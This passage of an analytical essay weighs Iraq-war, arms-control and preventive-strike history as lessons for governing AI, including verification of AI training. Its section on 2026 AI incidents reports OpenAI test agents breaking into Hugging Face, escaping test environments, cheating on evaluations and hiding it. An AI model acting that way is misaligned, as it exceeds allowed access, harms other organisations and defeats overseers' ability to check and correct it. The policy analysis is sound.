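In July 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a short essay applying this history to AI. Shlegeris claimed no expertise on the war, having only read a little about it and discussed the argument with AI models and one national security professional, so the essay is best read as a hypothesis about how politics works after a shock.

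Its main claim is that a shock can give power to a faction whose general outlook it seems to confirm, even if that faction's favourite policy would not have prevented the shock. Before the attacks of September 2001, hawks argued that rogue states were dangerous and that America should use its strength. The attacks made this outlook seem right, although Iraq had not carried them out. Similarly, an AI disaster far short of human extinction, perhaps a terrible act of misuse, could empower people who mainly worry about AI systems improving themselves and taking over. Shlegeris works on preventing AI takeover, so this is partly a warning to allies.

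Shlegeris also argued that elites drove the response to September 11, since the public was not calling for an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to advocate one. However, Gallup found that 52% of Americans already favoured sending troops to remove Saddam in February 2001, and 74% did that November, months before the administration's public campaign. Still, supporting an invasion when a pollster asks is different from calling for one. Officials chose Iraq from among several targets that voters were willing to accept.

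The officials also feared attacks far worse than the one that had just happened. Shlegeris notes that exercises in which a smallpox attack killed millions of Americans had terrified Cheney, whereas Covid-19 did not produce a comparable fear of worse pandemics. The exercise Stokes proposed on intervening against Chinese AI could similarly make an imagined catastrophe vivid enough to distort officials' judgement.

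Finally, Shlegeris warned that a newly empowered faction might choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. The occupation of Iraq is an example. After an AI disaster, a government might likewise seize data centres without knowing how to run them safely, or sabotage a foreign project that had nothing to do with the disaster.

### Replies to Shlegeris

Several readers doubted that an AI disaster would resemble September 11. One suggested that it would look more like the 2011 train collision at Wenzhou in China or the 2018 collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa. People were angry after both, but they blamed negligence. In 2002, many critics of the Iraq war were afraid of seeming to excuse an evil enemy. If an AI disaster involved no such enemy, opponents of a drastic response would be less afraid of this. The argument is persuasive for accidents, but much less so if a foreign government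 or a terrorist group uses AI to kill people, or if officials suspect that one has.

Another reader questioned whether the Iraq war needed a special explanation. The United States has fought many wars since 1945, including interventions in Grenada and Panama that did not follow an attack on American soil, so an account based on one extraordinary shock may explain too little. Shlegeris replied that Korea and the Gulf War, and arguably Vietnam, were responses to aggression, whereas the Iraq war was meant to prevent a future problem. Even if the reader is right, that is hardly reassuring, because it would mean that a government can talk itself into an unnecessary war without a shock.

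Others put more weight on oil, which may help explain why the United States had no ready plan to invade Saudi Arabia, even though most of the September 11 hijackers came from there. A crisis may widen the range of acceptable policies, but long-standing interests still rule some of them out.

The most constructive reply was to prepare better plans in advance. Readers cited the economist Milton Friedman's remark that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Officials under pressure may consider only two or three options, so it helps to have a sensible one ready, written by someone they already know and trust.

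Iraq supports this advice only in part. The idea of invading had been around since 1998, so preparation can just as easily help the advocates of a bad policy. Good plans can also go unused. In 2002 the State Department's Future of Iraq project brought together Iraqi exiles and experts to study how to run the country after Saddam, but the Pentagon took charge of the occupation and largely ignored their work. A plan for an AI emergency would need support in whichever agency was going to act, and people with the authority to carry it out.

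### The AI incidents of 2026

Shlegeris's prediction was first tested in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the account that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, gave senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

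Congress produced proposals quickly. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the bill, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, would also require companies to report incidents. In September, senators from both parties negotiated a broader law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

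The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and review by a committee of each company's board. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

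Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the accord. In October it gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that its first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. In December it agreed on dates with the companies, which are to hire auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

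Three stronger bills were before Congress by early December, but none had passed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate the SAFE AI Act as the toughest. The act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

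The measures differ in how well they match what went wrong at OpenAI.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Fit with the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to the government | Task force building a system | Close: officials cannot respond to a breach they do not know about |
| Making developers pay for damage their agents cause | Proposed in Congress | Close: one company's agents broke into another's computers |
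| Outside auditors and board reviews | Six companies have agreed | Partial: auditors might notice ignored warnings, but cannot compel a company to act |
| Power to shut down or block models | Proposed in several bills | Partial: useful only if officials learn of the danger in time |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Proposed in the SAFE AI Act | Loose: aimed mainly at a greater future danger |

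The last row comes closest to Shlegeris's prediction, since a break-in at one company helped create an opening for people worried about self-improving AI. Several of them testified before the Senate, including Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who warned of companies putting AIs in charge of making AIs. But their concern is much more closely linked to the break-in than Iraq was to September 11, because agents that escape their tests and hide what they have done are a small example of the loss of control that these researchers fear.

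They also did not gain control of policy. In 2001 the hawks already held the vice presidency and the top jobs at the Pentagon, so a frightened president could turn to people in his own administration. In 2026 the President opposed restrictions both before and after the breach. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wanted companies to be liable for damage by their agents, was at odds with much of his party and the White House. Security officials most clearly gained influence. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, and a defence undersecretary is building its reporting system. If a later incident pointed to China, people used to thinking about espionage and war would already be in charge.

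Elites did lead the response. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed that one Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of what motivated the Senate negotiations. But officials did less than voters said they wanted, the opposite of what critics of the Iraq war usually complain about. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

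So far, the shock has led to voluntary promises and unfinished bills, with no sign of a rush to use force. China came up mainly as a reason not to slow down, although Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This response is weak evidence about how a government would behave after a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage than September 11, and the agents belonged to an American company, so there was no foreign culprit to attack. It is also early. Five months after September 11, Bush had named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil", but the invasion was still more than a year away.

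### Warnings that governments ignored

Supporters of early action can answer that governments fail at least as often by doing too little. Many of them cite the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. September 11 is itself an example. The CIA gave Bush a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" on 6 August 2001, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the government's main failure was one of imagination.

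The same complaint applies to OpenAI. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Hobbhahn told senators that the recent incidents were "warning shots" and that the next one might be worse. Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never disclose many of the other incidents. On this view, the voluntary accord is the real failure of 2026. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until mid-2028 because of an 18-month delay.

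Underestimating threats and overreacting to them can each make the other more likely. American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and later failed to prevent the September 11 attacks. By 2002, few officials wanted to be the ones who had dismissed another threat. A government that ignores small AI incidents may likewise be more inclined to overreact to a large one.

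One useful test of an action is how much harm it would do if the warning behind it were false. After September 11, American regulators ordered airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors by April 2003. The doors guarded against the hijackers' method and would have done little harm if nobody had tried it again. The invasion of Iraq could be justified only if the fears behind it were correct. Audits and incident reports are like the doors in this respect. Bombing a data centre is closer to the invasion, because the attacker can't undo it after learning that the project was harmless.

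Advocates of MAIM would object that less drastic measures may not stop a rival that is months away from superintelligence, and that waiting for better evidence could mean waiting too long. Iraq does not refute this, since being wrong about one threat does not make a government wrong about the next. But the Bush administration also argued that waiting was dangerous, and people found that argument most convincing when they were afraid.

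## The case for negotiated limits with inspections

A government that fears a rival's technology can also bargain over it. Both sides accept limits, or one pays the other to stop, and inspectors check that they comply. Supporters of this approach think it has done more than force to contain dangerous weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) credits arms control with curbing missile defences, reducing the number of warheads on missiles and eliminating whole classes of nuclear weapon. A good deal of history supports this view, although the first serious attempt at such an agreement failed completely.

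### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials were prepared to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how a State Department committee asked a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to design a system for controlling atomic energy worldwide. The group concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refine the ore and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still have power stations and research laboratories under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single government would end up with most of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

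Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, hardened this plan before presenting it to the UN in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, private companies would do the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States continued making bombs.

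The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

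The order of the steps was a large part of the Soviet objection. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Inspectors might also find targets for American bombers, at a time when several American generals favoured preventive war. But a fairer sequence would probably not have persuaded Stalin, who had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945 and wanted no foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project.

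Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from the episode. A frightening new technology made radical ideas respectable, enough that the United States officially proposed giving up its nuclear monopoly. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch's team wanted only an agreement that required very little of the United States, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. American planners could take this approach because they expected their monopoly to last for years. One war plan assumed it would last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

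Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think it needed very different circumstances, such as rough military parity or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. They also warn against drawing too much from the outcome of one case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports a related conclusion by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. A freeze on AI training while American companies were ahead would invite the same objection from China.

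### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s the superpowers were trying to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from a small earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not technical calculations. Khrushchev worried about spies, while President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

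In the end they left out underground tests. The treaty they signed that August banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering the other's territory. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. A comprehensive test ban treaty followed in 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* credits that treaty with establishing a global norm against testing, even though it has never entered into force.

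### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious than the Baruch Plan and much more successful. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and agreed to let IAEA inspectors account for their nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

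In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Air strikes have never disarmed a country that already had nuclear weapons, but South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its account of the program.

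The treaty is only part of the reason more countries didn't build a bomb. Many members never wanted one, and others relied on American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan explored building one in the 1970s, Washington pressed them to stop, and neither could easily do without American support. The five nuclear powers have also been slow to meet their own obligations under the treaty. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose argument Hatz summarises, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. It is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restricting everyone else's AI than for them restricting each other's.

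### What the Iran deal limited

The 2015 agreement with Iran came closer to a direct trade of restraint for money. Iran accepted these limits in return for relief from sanctions:

- it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years;
- it would hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia to get there;
- it would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years;
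- it would remove the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium, and fill it with concrete;
- it would let inspectors monitor its supply chain from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, with a deadline of 24 days for settling disputes over access to other sites.

American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. He restored American sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. It began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level.

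Critics were right that the Iran deal's limits were temporary, but the US withdrawal ended them years early. Such a bargain is fragile when one president can make it and the next can abandon it. When Washington restored sanctions, Iran could not recover the uranium it had shipped abroad or the reactor core it had given up. A country asked to hand over AI chips would have good reason to demand something in return that the other side could not take back either.

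### Libya's disarmament under threat

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Secret talks with Britain and the United States had started in March, as the invasion of Iraq began. In October the two countries had arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American aircraft later flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

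The Bush administration presented Libya's disarmament as a benefit of the Iraq war. Martin Indyk, who had taken part in talks with Libya under President Clinton, replied that the Libyans had offered to give up their weapons programmes in 1999 because they wanted to escape sanctions. The war and the sanctions probably both mattered. The threat of force gave Gaddafi a reason to hurry, but he also needed to believe that disarming would make him safer. British and American negotiators assured the Libyans that they were not seeking to overthrow him.

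In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, NATO bombed those forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack, and Iran's supreme leader publicly drew a similar lesson. NATO governments could answer that they had intervened because of the uprising, but this would do little to reassure a dictator who expected to face one. Fearon's commitment problem applies here in reverse, because the stronger side could not bind itself to leave a disarmed country alone.

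### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why arms control is rare, since a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But a visit to check that a military base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting state too great an advantage in a war.

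A simplified version of their model, with made-up numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state has promised not to build a weapon. Trying in secret for a month costs it 0.05 and has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth 5. A month of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.45 before any penalty. The other state offers a reward R for compliance and withdraws it if the weapon appears or if inspectors catch an unsuccessful attempt, which they do with probability τ. Ignoring the delay before the penalty, the reward keeps the state honest if

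(0.1 + 0.9τ)R ≥ 0.45.

Suppose also that the deal makes the two states better off by a total of 1, so the inspecting state keeps 1 − R. It will stick to the deal only if 1 − R is at least as much as it could gain by attacking, using what its inspectors have seen.

| Chance of catching an unsuccessful attempt | Smallest reward that works | Left for the inspecting state | Gain from attacking if inspections reveal little | Gain from attacking if they reveal a lot |
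|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

If spies have only a 20% chance of detecting cheating, which might be all they can manage, the reward needed to prevent it exceeds the value of the deal. Better inspections make a deal possible if they reveal little else. If they also reveal a lot of other information, the inspecting state would rather attack at each of these detection rates, so the other state has no reason to admit inspectors.

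Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed UN inspectors partly because it feared the United States would use their access to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

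Technical ingenuity sometimes helps inspectors. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which revealed little else. They add that nobody has a comparable instrument for judging whether an AI system will prove harmful. Even good verification did not preserve the treaty, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, which limited long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

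*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some dual-use technologies are harder to control than others. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, that access exposes more secrets. AI seems to have both problems, because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

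### Monitoring AI training

Daley applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI in August 2026. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep training larger models as long as they gave warning.

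Daley's main claim is that, even with an agreement this modest, solving one problem can make another worse. More detailed records would provide more assurance but could also reveal valuable methods. Cryptography might let a chip prove how much work it had done without revealing what the work was, but the less it revealed, the more doubt would remain. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect cheating but also help them infer secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

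He also assumes that both governments want an agreement. A country that expects a small, temporary lead has reason to trade warnings, but one that expects a permanent lead does not. Trachtenberg (2025) objects more broadly in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the order that American negotiators hope to stabilise. But countries have reached arms control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. The Soviet Union and the United States held the 1963 talks only months after coming close to nuclear war.

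### Enforcement in current AI proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Abecassis, who doubts that MAIM would stop a determined rival, co-wrote it. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners of more than a small cluster of advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. It would pressure countries that refused to join, starting with measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack a project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

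MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, defend this last resort in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want the major powers to warn a country that is building a forbidden data centre, explain that they fear for their own lives, and destroy the data centre if the country continues. They would accept this even against a nuclear-armed country, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. This is preventive action under a treaty, and its justification depends heavily on that prediction. A government that put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% would find it much harder to accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

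In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI company workers made a milder request by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The statement does not call for a slowdown yet or mention punishing violators. These omissions helped it attract signatories who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary, including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares thought it understated the danger and questioned what security measures or oversight could do against a self-improving superintelligence.

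Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and has since gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, along with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could enforce these rules on American developers through ordinary law. Amodei favours cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

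The export controls may make China less willing to cooperate, but could also give Washington something to trade. The domestic part of the plan is also uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January might help, but expected White House resistance.

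### Whether agreements rest on force anyway

A supporter of MAIM could object that a treaty only postpones the use of force. Baruch fought to stop violators from using the veto, but Wallace pointed out that if a country broke an atomic treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, including by declaring war. Iran negotiated while sanctions cut deeply into its oil exports, and Libya negotiated while American troops were in Iraq. On this view, an AI treaty would still depend on coercion, as MAIM does, but with inspectors added.

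Defenders of treaties can reply that most violations do not lead to war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the penalty for cheating may be sanctions or a return to arming instead of an attack. When the United States decided that Russia had broken the 1987 missile treaty, it withdrew and began developing similar missiles of its own. The prospect of renewed competition can be enough to deter both sides from cheating if cheating brings only a limited advantage.

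That is less reassuring for AI. If success in the worked example is worth 10 instead of 5, the smallest workable reward at a 90% chance of detection rises to 1.04, slightly more than the deal is worth. Superintelligence could be worth far more, and resuming the race would not penalize a country that had already won it, so the penalty would have to include stopping the project. This helps explain why MIRI, which most fears such a project succeeding, includes military action in its draft, while Amodei, who wants development to continue at a slower pace, can rely on milder measures.

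An agreement could make force rarer and better aimed. Governments would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, inspectors could supply evidence, and the accused country would have a chance to stop. But a government that already wants to attack can also use that evidence. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duty to account for nuclear material. Israel, which had been preparing its strikes for months, attacked the next day, and inspectors then lost access to the bombed sites. A government deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would have to consider what happened to Iran.

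## Whether attacks on nuclear programmes stopped them

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about whether attacks stop nuclear programmes, as well as about policy. Hendrycks and Khoja offer the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a model, which assumes that such campaigns work. Critics of force often answer that bombing leads a government to hide its programme and want a bomb more.

An attack can delay a nuclear programme by destroying things that take years to replace, and it can also change how badly the government wants a weapon. Outsiders may lose sight of the programme if inspectors leave or the work moves underground. Other countries may respond too, for example by refusing to sell replacement parts or by burying their own plants. A raid that delays a bomb by two years may still be a mistake if it leaves the government determined to build one in secret.

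### Osirak

A bomb can use plutonium instead of highly enriched uranium, and reactors produce plutonium as they run. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused but instead sold Iraq Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor much less suited to producing it. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, nevertheless called the purchase a step towards "an Arab atomic weapon".

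Israel tried sabotage first. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging reactor cores that were about to be shipped to Iraq. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Iraqi reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

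The raid is well regarded. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued more carefully that even a short delay was enough, because Iraq then lost the Gulf War and spent the next decade under sanctions and inspections.

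Reiter's 2005 paper, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, challenged this account, starting with how little plutonium the reactor could make. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms, and an Iraqi bomb would probably have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
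| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

All these figures assume that nobody interfered. But French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and use far more fuel than normal research required. Reiter concluded that France would have noticed and stopped supplying the fuel.

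His confidence in inspections is the most questionable part of this argument. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, and later in the decade it hid a weapons programme from them, partly at the complex where Osirak had stood. France's control of the fuel is a better reason to think that Iraq would have failed, because Iraq couldn't have run the reactor without fuel even if it had misled the inspectors.

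After the raid, by Reiter's account, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and had him work on a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed his intentions. Inspectors kept confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq learned to enrich uranium elsewhere. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

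In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". Ten years after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about Iraq's intentions before the raid. Reiter wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a defector. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer's account implies that Israel provoked the programme it had feared, while Hamza's implies that Israel enlarged one that was already under way.

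### What Iraq would have done without the raid

How long the raid delayed Iraq depends on what would have happened without it. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, pointed out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He credited the raid with this because it had pushed Iraq from plutonium towards uranium enrichment, which proved extremely difficult.

In 1991 Iraq's scientists still had not finished designing the explosives that compress a bomb's core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and both kinds of bomb need these. Reiter therefore thinks that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not attacked Osirak.

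It is also hard to know how much of what followed was a response to the raid. Iraq was fighting Iran, a much larger country, and might have expanded its programme anyway. François Mitterrand had become president of France in May 1981 and wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. His government might have switched Iraq to a new fuel much less suitable for making plutonium even if Israel had not attacked.

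The programme ended for a reason unrelated to the Israeli strike. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out, and inspectors then dismantled what the coalition bombing had missed. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* suggests that the programme might have produced a bomb if Saddam had not given the coalition cause to attack. It cites the case as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful strike leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

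Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and later led Israeli military intelligence, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best. The criticism is fair for Iraq, because although the raid closed one route to a bomb, Iraq spent the next nine years working harder on another.

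### The Syrian reactor

Syria is a better example for supporters of preventive strikes. The reactor near al-Kibar was of the plutonium-making type that France had refused to sell to Iraq. Israel destroyed it in September 2007, when it was nearly complete. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more, and put up a new building on the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

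Nobody has shown that Syria tried again. It had relied on North Korean help, which would have been much harder to obtain in secret a second time. But the civil war that began in 2011 would have made any large secret project difficult anyway. Investigators never found a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, so Syria may have been further from a bomb than the reactor suggested.

Defenders of Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor add that the Islamic State took over the area in 2014 and might otherwise have captured the reactor. That is a real benefit, but Israel could not have foreseen it, so the decision should be judged on what Israel knew at the time. It knew that North Korea was helping a hostile government build a reactor that was nearly finished.

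### Stuxnet and later sabotage

Stuxnet attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which already had thousands of working centrifuges. The software took over the industrial controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. It spun them too fast for a few minutes, waited about a month, and then slowed them almost to a stop. It also hid the changes from the plant's engineers, who had to work out why the machines kept failing.

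Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, attributed this to Stuxnet. Obama administration officials privately put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to the journalist David Sanger. Other experts doubted this estimate, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing throughout 2010. By the time of the 2015 deal, Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before Stuxnet. The programme survived the sabotage, although Iran might have had more centrifuges without it.

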